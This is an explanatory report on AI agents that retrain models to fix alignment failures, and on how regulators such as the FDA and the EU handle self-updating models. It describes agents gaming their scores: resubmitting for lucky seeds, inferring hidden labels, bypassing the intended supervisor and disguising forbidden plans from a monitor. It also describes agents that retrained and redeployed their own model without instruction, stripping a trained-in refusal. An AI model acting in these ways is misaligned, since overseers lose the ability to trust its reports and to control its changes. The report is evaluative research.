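A3 sets aside about 10 per cent of its hypotheses for a final test, choosing ones that differ clearly from the rest, such as the most complicated. The rest supply the training data (70 per cent) and the validation data (20 per cent), which A3 uses to compare its attempts. It retrains the model by adjusting a small set of added weights, and mixes in ordinary training data so that the model keeps its other skills. After each attempt, it reads the results log and changes the learning rate, the data mixture or the emphasis on each hypothesis. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, grades the answers.

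Zhang and colleagues tried this on three faults in Qwen-2.5-7B Instruct, a small open model: sycophancy, taking sides on political questions, and "nesting jailbreaks", which combine several simple tricks to obtain harmful content. They aimed for a failure rate below 5 per cent, a loss of no more than 1 per cent on capability tests, and as few over-defensive answers as possible. On A3's set-aside sycophancy test, the retrained model failed 5.3 per cent of the time and was over-defensive on 1.1 per cent of harmless requests.

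A3 wrote that test itself, so benchmarks from other researchers are better evidence. The failure rate fell from 68 to 42 per cent on a published sycophancy benchmark, and the score rose from 46 to 70 per cent on a published test of political neutrality. Two capability scores hardly changed in either case. The two sycophancy tests use different tasks, but 42 per cent is much higher than the 5.3 per cent failure rate on A3's own test, which suggests that A3's test covered only part of the problem.

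The gains also depended on the model. On Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, A3 lowered the sycophancy failure rate by only a little more than 2 per cent. Llama lost other skills easily, so A3 used 85 per cent of the training budget for ordinary data to protect them. Fixed settings would have done worse. When Zhang and colleagues reused settings that had suited Qwen, Llama's score on a knowledge test fell from 46 to 12 per cent.

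People still picked the three faults, described the right behaviour, designed the judge's instructions and set the limits. For political neutrality, Zhang and colleagues wanted the model to present opposing views on political questions but to answer factual questions without hedging. Someone else might divide political from factual questions differently, and A3 would then train a different model. A3 also stops once it has retrained the model, so somebody has to decide whether to deploy it.

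### Agents that invent the training method

A3 mostly chose data and settings for one kind of training. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner let agents devise the method too. For each of ten failures, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any result. A monitoring model checked the code against the rules, which forbade using benchmark data or copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes, a separate program scored it, and the result went onto a leaderboard all five agents could read.

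The score for each benchmark b was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the training closed:

closed(b) = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

If a model was honest 60 per cent of the time before training and 90 per cent afterwards, the method closed 75 per cent of the gap to perfect honesty. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this score over three to five benchmarks, which falls below the ordinary average when progress is uneven and is zero if any benchmark doesn't improve. For example, closing 80 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and 5 per cent on a third gives a geometric mean of 32 per cent, compared with an ordinary average of 55.

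Chen and colleagues report these results for the best method in each main run. They later tried each method on a larger model, and the last column gives that model's size relative to the one the agents had trained.

| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the user's goal | 96% | 2 times |
| Deception | Says what it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% | 4.5 times |
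| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% | 2 times |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with disguised harmful requests | 67% | 1.8 times |
| Social bias | Lets a person's group shape what it writes | 60% | 2 times |
| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information it should protect | 57% | 3.7 times |
| Power seeking | Acts covertly or harmfully to gain an advantage | 41% | 4.7 times |
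| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% | 2.7 times |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% | 2 times |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 2 times |

For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety research proposed 30 methods for fixing seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each. Anthropic reports that the agents closed an average of 85 per cent of the deception gap over several runs, while six researchers' proposals closed an average of 20 per cent.

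Those averages exaggerate the agents' lead. The 85 per cent figure averages only the agents' best attempts, each picked from about 150. The agents got a score after every attempt, whereas the researchers never saw a result and couldn't revise their proposals. Anthropic puts the agents' best deception method only 20 per cent ahead of the best human one. Both methods centred on training the model to answer under pressure as it would answer a plain question.

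Picking the highest of many noisy scores also overstates the winner's performance. If 150 methods each had a true score of 50 per cent of the gap closed, and each measurement had a standard error of 3 percentage points, the top measured score would be about 58 per cent. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and don't treat the contest as a direct comparison.

Even so, the agents' best methods beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The language model cost about $4 per agent-hour, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from the researchers' ideas and 30 without them, and the two sets did about equally well. For failures that software can score, a person's time seems better spent choosing and checking the benchmarks than suggesting methods.

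Chen and colleagues also tested whether a weaker model could repair a stronger one, which laboratories might want in future. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 examples, it closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8. However, the 65 per cent was measured with the same kind of audit that Sonnet 5 was trying to improve results on, and it covers only the ten failures. The released model's training had to serve many other purposes.

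### Why some tests have to stay hidden

An agent with 150 attempts at a benchmark can find changes that help only on that benchmark. Chen and colleagues gave one team a single prompt-injection benchmark to improve on, and the winning method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks that the team had never seen, it closed 2.0 per cent of the gap on one and −11.9 per cent on the other, meaning that the model got worse on the second. An operator who looked only at the first result would have deployed the method without knowing that the improvement hardly carried over to other benchmarks.

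A repeat of the test used three teams working on jailbreaks, each with a different benchmark. Every team improved its own score, but the average change on the tests it hadn't seen was close to zero. A model can also score well on a jailbreak benchmark by refusing everything. With some methods, the model answered only 6 per cent of harmless requests, when the required minimum was 58 per cent. On one benchmark, the methods that a gate rejected for excessive refusal closed 80 per cent of the gap, while those it accepted closed 29 per cent.

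The same problem appeared when twelve agents spent a week improving ten safety measures at once on a 32-billion-parameter model. The highest-scoring version reached 48 on a combined scale of 0 to 100, but it failed the gate because it refused too many harmless requests. The best version that passed scored 22. Over-refusal was a reason for 69 of the run's 73 rejections. Without that gate, the loop would have selected a less useful model and reported a much larger safety gain.

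In the main runs, the agents had to improve scores on several benchmarks. For each failure, Chen and colleagues kept another benchmark hidden, using file permissions to stop the agents from reading it. The top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures, and the gains carried over to the larger models. This is good evidence that the methods changed more than the scores on the visible benchmarks, although some hidden benchmarks closely resembled the visible ones. For power seeking, the hidden test used different games from the same collection as the visible test.

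A hidden benchmark serves as a fixed reference because the loop can't adjust it. It becomes less useful once somebody uses it to choose between methods, as Chen and colleagues did before their later tests. For those tests they therefore used Petri, a tool in which one language model invents scenarios and talks to the model under test, and a judge scores the worst behaviour in the conversation. They didn't use these audits to select any methods. The repaired models did better on almost every failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns.

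The audits also suggest that the last part of the climb added little. Chen and colleagues audited methods from different places on two leaderboards, with scores from 1 to 10 and lower being safer:

| Failure | Untrained model | Middling method | Winning method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 7.5 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Prompt injection | 8.7 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

For deception, the winning method was no safer than a middling one, despite its much better benchmark score. Four methods for each of two failures are too few to establish where the gains stop, but an operator could reasonably stop such a search early or audit several good methods instead of only the winner.

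The gate for general ability was fairly loose. It tested knowledge, arithmetic and instruction following, and rejected a method only for a statistically clear loss. With 200 instruction-following prompts, a drop of less than about 11 to 13 percentage points could pass. Scores on that test fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Any one of these drops could be noise, but a drop in all ten looks like a real loss. If an automatic loop repaired one fault after another and compared each new model only with the one before it, every repair could pass this gate while the model lost a great deal of ability overall.

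Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure. Some failures are too new or too rare to have a benchmark. The team did not test whether the repairs survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, and a repair may have damaged abilities that nobody measured. They also note that their 28 volunteers may not represent the strongest researchers, who might have produced better ideas with more time and resources.

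### Agents that game their own scores

An earlier experiment gave agents more freedom and produced more cheating. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, set agents a problem that stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A weak model labels some data, with mistakes, and a stronger model has to learn from those labels. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

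PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the strong model's accuracy when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher were 60 per cent accurate and the ceiling were 80 per cent, a student at 70 per cent would have a PGR of 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods on a task that involved choosing the better of two chat replies, and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. The best idea also worked on new datasets in mathematics and coding, but another good one failed on coding. When Wen and colleagues tried a leading idea on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production software, it gained half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that they applied it poorly, but the result shows that a large gain in a small experiment can disappear in a production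 model.

The agents could submit answers to the scoring service without limit. Some retried with different random seeds and kept the luckiest result, or used the returned scores to infer hidden labels. Others found accidental patterns in the data that predicted the right answers. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked, bypassing the weak teacher whose supervision they were meant to study. The researchers had predicted none of this, and when they blocked one trick, the agents found others.

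The scoring rules allowed high scores without the intended work, as happened with the broken tool calls in Cursor's live training. Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict. Some patterns in mathematics and coding even held on test questions that Wen and colleagues had chosen to differ from the training data. They therefore recommend trying each idea on entirely new datasets, since a hidden portion of the old dataset may contain the same shortcut.

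The August study was stricter and found less cheating. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4 per cent, and a second review confirmed them. In 26 cases, the agent had resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. Ten cases used training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight the agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewing model. Some cases fell into more than one category. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported method.

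The 2.4 per cent covers only the cheating the monitor found. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most cases, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning, though later models may not. Chen and colleagues also note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more intent on its score could tamper with the evaluation itself.

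### When there is no score to climb

Agents in these experiments could try an idea and learn within hours whether it worked. Much safety research offers no such feedback. For example, no benchmark can settle which risks from future systems deserve attention first, so somebody has to judge which projects are worth doing. An agent that ran the whole repair would have to make similar judgements about which faults matter and how to measure them.

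*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can judge research proposals as experienced researchers do. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five and about which the researchers were highly confident. For each pair, a model has to pick the proposal the researchers preferred.

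The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for other researchers. Guessing would score 50 per cent, and with only 92 pairs the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so the model's score is barely distinguishable from chance. Two other leading models, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, scored near 50 per cent.

Fable 5 did better, at 69 per cent, when the two proposals answered different research questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals address the same question, models give too much weight to how well each one answers it as posed. The researchers expect that future models could perform as well as people.

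The human standard is also uncertain. Before discussion, researchers agreed only 53 per cent of the time by one estimate, and the benchmark reaches 77 per cent by leaving out the less clear cases. A reader of *TASTE* objected on the forum LessWrong that the researchers seemed to have spent only about 10 minutes on each proposal, and that Fable 5 had done little reasoning and no web searches. More effort might improve both the researchers' judgements and the model's. The test measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which project would succeed. Even so, its results give no reason to let a current model choose the goals of a repair by itself.

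### Agents that retrained themselves during maintenance

In September 2026, news reports described AI agents that had retrained and replaced their own underlying models during routine maintenance. The primary source, *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* by the AI security laboratory Irregular, describes controlled experiments, not an incident at a company. TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* adds that the model came from Alibaba's Qwen family and that the tests ran in a secured environment.

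One model powered both a coding agent and the application that the agent had to maintain. The application translated plain requests into a made-up query language and at first got every test query wrong. The researchers told the agent that users were getting wrong answers and asked it to make the system handle the queries. The agent had access to the application's code, the model's weights and training tools, and could deploy a new version, but nobody told it to train or replace anything.

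The agent traced the errors to the shared model, fine-tuned it and put the new version into service. The application and every later instance of the agent then ran on that version. Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had training tools and the model's weights, and less likely when there was an obvious fix in the application's code. Capable models proposed it even without any hint in the task or the code, but they completed the whole update less reliably.

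Retraining also changed more than the translations. In one test, the new model could reproduce three of six made-up values that the researchers had planted in the training data, including an access key and a home address. In another, where the complaint was that the application refused too many questions, the update removed a refusal that the researchers had deliberately trained into the model.

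## How do regulators approve a model that keeps changing?

Regulators can approve a changing model by approving a plan for its changes in advance. An ordinary approval covers one version, which the manufacturer has tested and the regulator has reviewed. A retraining loop can replace that version within weeks. Reviewing every replacement would make updates much slower, but without any review, the approval would soon cover a version no longer in use.

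### What a change plan contains

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses such plans for medical devices that contain AI. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how a manufacturer can include a plan in its application to sell a device. If FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again. The current edition, FDA's August 2025 version of the guidance, recommends the same three parts:

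- **Description of modifications:** the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
- **Modification protocol:** how it will develop, test and release each change.
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of the changes, and how it will limit the risks.

In the 2024 text, FDA wants a limited number of specific changes, each linked to its own test. The manufacturer describes how it will collect new data, what will trigger retraining (drift, for example), which parts of the model may change and what score an update must reach. The test data must be separate from the training data and should generally come from different hospitals or clinics. The manufacturer compares each update with both the original device and the last modified version. If an update fails and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it records the result and doesn't release the update.

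One of FDA's hypothetical examples is software that sounds an alarm when an intensive care patient becomes unstable. The plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, provided that the software still catches nearly as many real emergencies as the original, within a fixed margin. A retrained version that meets both conditions can go into service. If it can also predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer can't advertise this without a new application, because the plan included no method for testing predictions.

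In another example, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings. The plan covers the change, but the manufacturer has to use a different reference standard (the method for deciding what the right answer was), so it must submit a new application. This rule matters for automatic loops because a loop that changes the definition of a correct answer can make almost any update pass.

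The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan generally breaks the law. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the August 2025 version also covers labelling, quality systems and the changes that still require a new submission.

### Automatic updates under a plan

FDA is willing to consider plans in which software installs updates by itself. The manufacturer has to state whether each change will be automatic, manual or a mixture, how often updates will come, and whether all devices will get the same ones. FDA suggests setting limits on how far automatic updates can go and discussing them with the agency before submitting an application. FDA doesn't say what the limits should be. It will weigh the risks and benefits of each device, and its own experience with similar plans.

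A plan replaces FDA's approval of each update, but it may not replace the manufacturer's own approval. The 2024 text cites quality rules that require manufacturers to review and approve design changes and to document the approval. FDA doesn't explain how this would work for a device that updates continuously. A manufacturer could perhaps approve the range of permitted updates once, but it would be sensible to ask FDA first.

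The guidance says less about reversing a bad update. Its long appendix of topics to consider includes one question about whether the manufacturer will have criteria or a plan for rollback. FDA does expect manufacturers to monitor safety and performance after each change. For an automatic loop, a rollback plan seems at least as important as the test before release, because any test will miss some bad updates.

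*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes a real plan for updating Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. The updated version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original device. In subgroups of patients, it could perform no more than a set margin worse than the previous version. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. The overall targets stay fixed across updates, but the subgroup standard would shift if the manufacturer always compared each update with the version just before it.

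Most manufacturers don't use these plans. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found them in 28 of 168 devices authorised in 2024, or 17 per cent. *2025 Year in Review*, from the consultancy Innolitics, puts the share at 10 per cent of AI device clearances in 2025, and the firm's *March 2026* counts two plans among 24 clearances that month. The tallies may not cover the same kinds of device, so they don't establish a decline. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* counts 1,614 authorisations in total up to June 2026.

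RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports that a research letter in *JAMA Health Forum* calls the low use of predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) a "missed opportunity" to improve devices. Presumably even fewer devices retrain themselves, because a plan can cover a change as simple as making skin-lesion software work on more smartphones.

Medical devices that use generative AI may need a different approach, and FDA published a discussion paper on them in August 2026 (FDA, 2026). Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) explains that these devices can change through their prompts, guardrails or underlying model, which makes it harder to confine them to one intended use. FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval and rely more on monitoring afterwards.

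### How quality slips when every update passes

Small losses in accuracy can add up even if each update passes a valid test. Suppose a model is 90 per cent accurate and the test accepts any update that is no more than one percentage point less accurate than the current version. The first update can lower accuracy to 89 per cent, the second to 88 and the tenth to 80. A reviewer who looked at any single update would find it acceptable.

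A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new drug is no more than a set margin worse than an existing one. If each new drug becomes the standard for the next, effectiveness can slowly decline, which drug researchers call bio-creep. The problem is worse for software because a company can produce a new version much faster than a new drug.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated bio-creep in software that sorts patients into two groups. They measured sensitivity (the share of sick patients caught) and specificity (the share of healthy patients cleared). An update was acceptable if it improved at least one measure and lost no more than five points on either. The required improvement makes this rule stricter than the one-point example, where an update could pass without improving anything.

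They compared six policies:

- **Fixed** keeps the first model forever.
- **Blind** approves every update.
- **Baseline** compares each update with the first model.
- **Reset** compares each update with the model now in use.
- **BAC**, short for bad approval count, compares each update with every version approved so far and limits the expected number of bad approvals.
- **BABR**, short for bad approval and benchmark ratios, does the same but allows more approvals after a proven improvement.

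In the first simulation, a manufacturer kept proposing models that were 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating between the two. Each proposal was acceptable compared with the model in use, but every pair of updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points. In the second, the proposed models improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of getting worse and ten of getting better. In the third, the manufacturer retrained the same kind of model on a growing dataset. The table gives sensitivity in per cent, averaged over 50 runs:

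| Policy | Steady decline, at the end | Rise and fall, at the end | Growing data, average over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 78.8 | 69.7 | 57.4 |
| Blind | not reported | 71.1 | 92.2 |
| Baseline | 77.9 | 74.9 | 84.5 |
| Reset | 71.5 | 80.1 | 84.0 |
| BAC | 77.8 | 79.9 | 82.5 |
| BABR | 77.7 | 79.9 | 82.5 |

Under Reset, sensitivity fell by about seven points in the steady decline, and specificity fell by nearly as much. Reset did well in the second simulation, presumably because models that were getting worse on both measures couldn't meet the requirement to improve on one of them. Baseline did badly only in the second simulation, where the first model was so poor that later models could lose much of what earlier ones had gained and still beat it. Baseline approved about 43 versions there, whereas BAC and BABR approved about three and kept most of the gains.

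The last column shows the disadvantage of caution when data is growing. Nearly all the updates were good, and approving them blindly gave the best average result. BAC and BABR reached almost the same sensitivity as Blind, about 95 per cent compared with 96, but they took longer, so patients would have had a worse model than necessary in the meantime. Both policies were still far better than never updating.

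FDA's two comparisons, with the original device and with the last version, combine Baseline and Reset. They prevent a long slide below the original but don't fully protect later improvements. Suppose a device starts at 70 per cent, improves to 80 and then goes through updates at 76, 72 and 68. With a margin of five points, all three updates pass both comparisons, although the last is 12 points below the best version. If each update had to be compared with every approved version, the one at 72 would have failed because it is eight points below 80.

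Most AI devices reach the US market after the manufacturer shows that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has a change plan, FDA requires manufacturers to compare the new device with the version from before any changes under the plan, so a competitor can't benefit from an older product's gradual decline. But once FDA has cleared the changed version in a later application, manufacturers can use that version for the comparison. FDA says it will look at the device's current performance when it reviews that application, but it doesn't intend to review the earlier planned changes again.

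### An error budget for updates

A comparison with every earlier version doesn't stop errors from accumulating when a loop repeats its test. At 5 per cent per test, 15 independent tests of bad updates have a 54 per cent chance of accepting at least one. BAC handles this with an error budget. If αₜ is the error chance allowed for the update proposed at time t, BAC requires that

Σ αₜ ≤ α

over a moving window of time. Feng and colleagues set α at 0.2 and the window at 15 periods. If a manufacturer proposed 15 updates in that window and divided the budget equally, each test could have an error chance of only about 1.3 per cent. The manufacturer gets its budget back as old tests leave the window.

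A stricter test needs more data. In a simple one-sided comparison, lowering the chance of wrongly approving an update from 5 to 1.3 per cent takes about 50 per cent more cases to keep an 80 per cent chance of recognising a good one. A company that proposes fewer, better updates can allocate more of its error budget to each. The budget therefore discourages companies from submitting every output of a retraining loop in the hope that one will pass.

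Comparing an update with more of the earlier versions doesn't use up more of the budget, because BAC tests it against the oldest version first and stops at the first failure, a procedure statisticians call gatekeeping. A bad update therefore has to beat a version it shouldn't beat before it can go any further.

BABR lets the manufacturer earn a larger budget. It keeps a benchmark, which is the last approved version that proved better than the benchmark before it. The limit is then

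Σ αₜ / (1 + number of new benchmarks) ≤ α

One proven improvement in the window doubles the budget from 0.2 to 0.4. When updates brought large gains, BABR found them slightly faster than BAC, and its average specificity was 75.7 per cent, compared with 75.3 for BAC, 77.0 for Reset and 79.0 for Blind. When gains were small, BABR rarely found a new benchmark and behaved much like BAC.

The window also limits the guarantee, which controls bad approvals within any 15 periods but not over the product's whole life. An endless window would eventually use up the budget and stop all updates. Feng and colleagues therefore suggest that experts could do a full review every couple of years, with an automatic policy approving updates in between. This seems a better use of reviewers than asking them to approve every weekly update, provided they compare the model with all its earlier versions and not just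 the latest.

### When the patients change too

These guarantees assume that the population stays the same, or at least that a model that is better now will remain better, yet a changing population is the main reason to have a retraining loop. Feng and colleagues also tested a case where the models' ranking kept changing. The proposed models were worse on average than the one in use but looked better at certain times. BAC approved some of them, and average sensitivity was 68.7 per cent, compared with 71.2 per cent for keeping the first model.

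*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) develops a policy for approving model updates when the data change over time. The policy starts with many approval strategies, from very cautious to very optimistic, and gives more weight to those that have worked well on recent data. It can also blend several versions of the model instead of choosing one. Most importantly, it can abstain, so that the software makes no prediction and leaves the case to a doctor.

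Abstaining has a fixed cost δ, on the same scale as the loss from a wrong prediction. With a margin ε, the policy guarantees that

average expected loss ≤ δ + ε

If the loss for abstaining is 0.10 and the margin is 0.02, the average loss can't exceed 0.12, however bad the proposed updates are. Earlier methods for changing data guaranteed only nearly the same performance as the best available sequence of models, which might itself be poor. In simulations and on real data, Feng's policy abstained more when performance dropped often and approved updates quickly when conditions were stable.

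The guarantee requires that the population change only gradually and that every period provide a random sample of cases with known outcomes. A lender that waits a year for each outcome doesn't have such a sample. The bound also applies to an average, so it can hold even if the software performs badly in one month. Software can also meet the bound by abstaining on most cases, so a hospital would need enough doctors to handle those cases.

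None of these policies would catch the hospital model that retrained on treated patients, because its predictions match the observed outcomes.

### The cost of reusing one test set

Picking the best of many scores on one test set rewards luck, as it did when AI agents made about 150 attempts at a benchmark. Take 1,000 test cases and a model whose true accuracy is 90 per cent. Its measured accuracy varies by chance with a standard deviation of

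√(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) ≈ 0.95 percentage points

If a loop produces 50 equally good candidates and their errors are independent, the best score will be about 2.25 standard deviations above the average. The winner will therefore appear to be about 92.1 per cent accurate, although nothing has improved. A gate that required a one-point gain over 90 per cent would almost certainly approve it. Versions of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so luck would usually have a smaller effect than this.

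The false gain can also restart the loop. If the operator records 92.1 per cent as the model's expected accuracy, accuracy will seem to fall by two points as soon as the model goes into service. A monitor could report this as drift and trigger another round of retraining, in which the best of another 50 candidates would again be chosen partly by luck.

Enlarging the test set reduces the overestimate only slowly. With 4,000 cases, the winner's score would still be about one point too high. Reducing the number of candidates from 50 to five has about the same effect and requires no extra test cases. The most direct remedy is to test the winner once more on fresh cases, where its expected score is 90 per cent again.

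Fresh cases can be expensive to collect, particularly for rare diseases. If 5 per cent of patients have the disease, only about 50 of every 1,000 new patients can be used to measure how often the software catches it. At a true sensitivity of 90 per cent, the estimate from those 50 has a standard deviation of more than four percentage points. A test this small couldn't reliably detect a one-point loss, so a manufacturer that retrains its model monthly might have to pool several months of data or update less often.

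The policies in the bio-creep study test each update only on data collected after the developer has proposed it, so the developer can't have fitted the model to those data. Feng and colleagues also mention methods from machine-learning competitions, where entrants submit repeatedly to the same test set, but these methods can't evaluate an update that uses a measurement missing from that set.

FDA doesn't forbid reusing a test set, but it asks manufacturers who plan to do so how they will keep developers from learning too much about the cases and results. One simple measure is to report only whether an update passed, since an exact score gives the developer more to tune against. Even pass-or-fail results leak some information if the loop can submit updates without limit.

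FDA also lets a manufacturer repeat a failed test if the manufacturer finds that the cause had nothing to do with the change plan. That is reasonable if, say, a computer fault corrupted the images. But if a bad update has a 5 per cent chance of passing each independent test, it has a 14 per cent chance of passing at least one of three. The manufacturer should count every attempt against the error budget unless it can show that the earlier test was invalid.

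### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, also lets providers plan changes in advance. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring, judging creditworthiness and many medical devices. Before selling such a system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that it meets the Act's requirements, and a substantial modification requires a new assessment.

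Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that keep learning after release. Changes to the system and its performance don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. A lender could therefore document a monthly recalibration and its limits, then run it without a new assessment each month. The exception would no longer apply if the loop exceeded those limits in a way that affected compliance, or if the lender began using the model for a different purpose.

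This resembles FDA's plan, but for most high-risk uses outside regulated products, including credit scoring, the provider carries out the assessment itself, without review by an outside body. The Act doesn't require a comparison with the original version or set an error budget. A provider could write a plan that allowed bio-creep, although the Act would still require it to keep accuracy at an appropriate level throughout the system's life.

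Article 15 requires providers of systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and to take measures against any feedback loops that remain. A predictive policing system would create such a loop if it trained on crimes found by patrols it had directed.

Article 14 of the Act requires human oversight of the system's operation, but it doesn't require a person to review each update or approve a planned retraining. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much. The Act comes closest to case-by-case approval in its rule for remote biometric identification, which generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

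These rules were originally due to apply to uses such as hiring and credit from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In May 2026, negotiators for the EU's member states and the European Parliament agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

### Bank models that recalibrate themselves

Bank supervisors rely less on approving plans and more on checking how a bank controls its models. In the United States, the main guidance for many years was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve issued in 2011. It called for ongoing monitoring, validation by people independent of the model's developers, and further validation after material changes. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and the other federal bank regulators replaced it with guidance that lets banks match their checks more closely to each model's risk. The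 new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents but still covers conventional credit models that retrain themselves.

In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) has applied its own principles, SS1/23, since May 2024. Banks have to rank their models by importance and complexity, and independent staff have to validate them. The rules are stricter for models that a bank uses to calculate how much capital it must hold against losses on its loans. The bank needs the PRA's permission to make a material change to such a model, but only has to notify the PRA of smaller changes. A loop could therefore make routine adjustments to a capital model, but it couldn't lawfully deploy a material change by itself.

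In both countries, much depends on what counts as material. A lender's software might shift its predicted default rates by a tenth of a percentage point every month, which no one would call material. After two years of shifts in the same direction, the predictions would have moved by 2.4 points, almost half of a 5 per cent default rate. A bank can catch this by comparing each new version with the one its validators last examined, instead of with last month's.

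## Does human review catch what automatic checks miss?

People sometimes notice a fault that every automatic check has missed, but this helps only if they can stop the release. In April 2025, testers at OpenAI had doubts about an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI released the update anyway and withdrew it within days.

### The GPT-4o update

The update combined several changes, including fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each change had looked beneficial by itself. Together they seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Sycophancy here includes flattery and general agreement as well as giving in on questions of fact.

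In OpenAI's usual checks, the new model generally did well on the automatic tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before launch, and some of them said this one felt slightly off. The company weighed their unease against the good test results and chose to launch.

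OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that the model was behaving badly. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

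OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. But *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss the problem, according to three employees. On either account, the testers could not stop the release, because OpenAI let failed safety tests block a launch but not doubts about the model's personality.

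People made the decisions in this staged release, so it wasn't an unattended loop. An automatic gate that used the same numbers would have released the update too. The case also looks clearer in hindsight than it could have at the time, because OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers had doubts about updates that turned out to be fine. If they had doubts about half of all releases, giving them a veto would block many good updates.

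OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, add tests for sycophancy, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce small updates along with their known limitations.

The rollback only partly fixed the sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI returned to a version from late March that was also sycophantic, because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. According to Silberling (2026), in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model*, GPT-4o was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy when OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

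### How often reviewers catch errors

Most controlled studies of human review test people who check single answers or pieces of code, not whole model updates. An update is probably harder to judge, because the reviewer must infer its effect on thousands of cases from a few examples.

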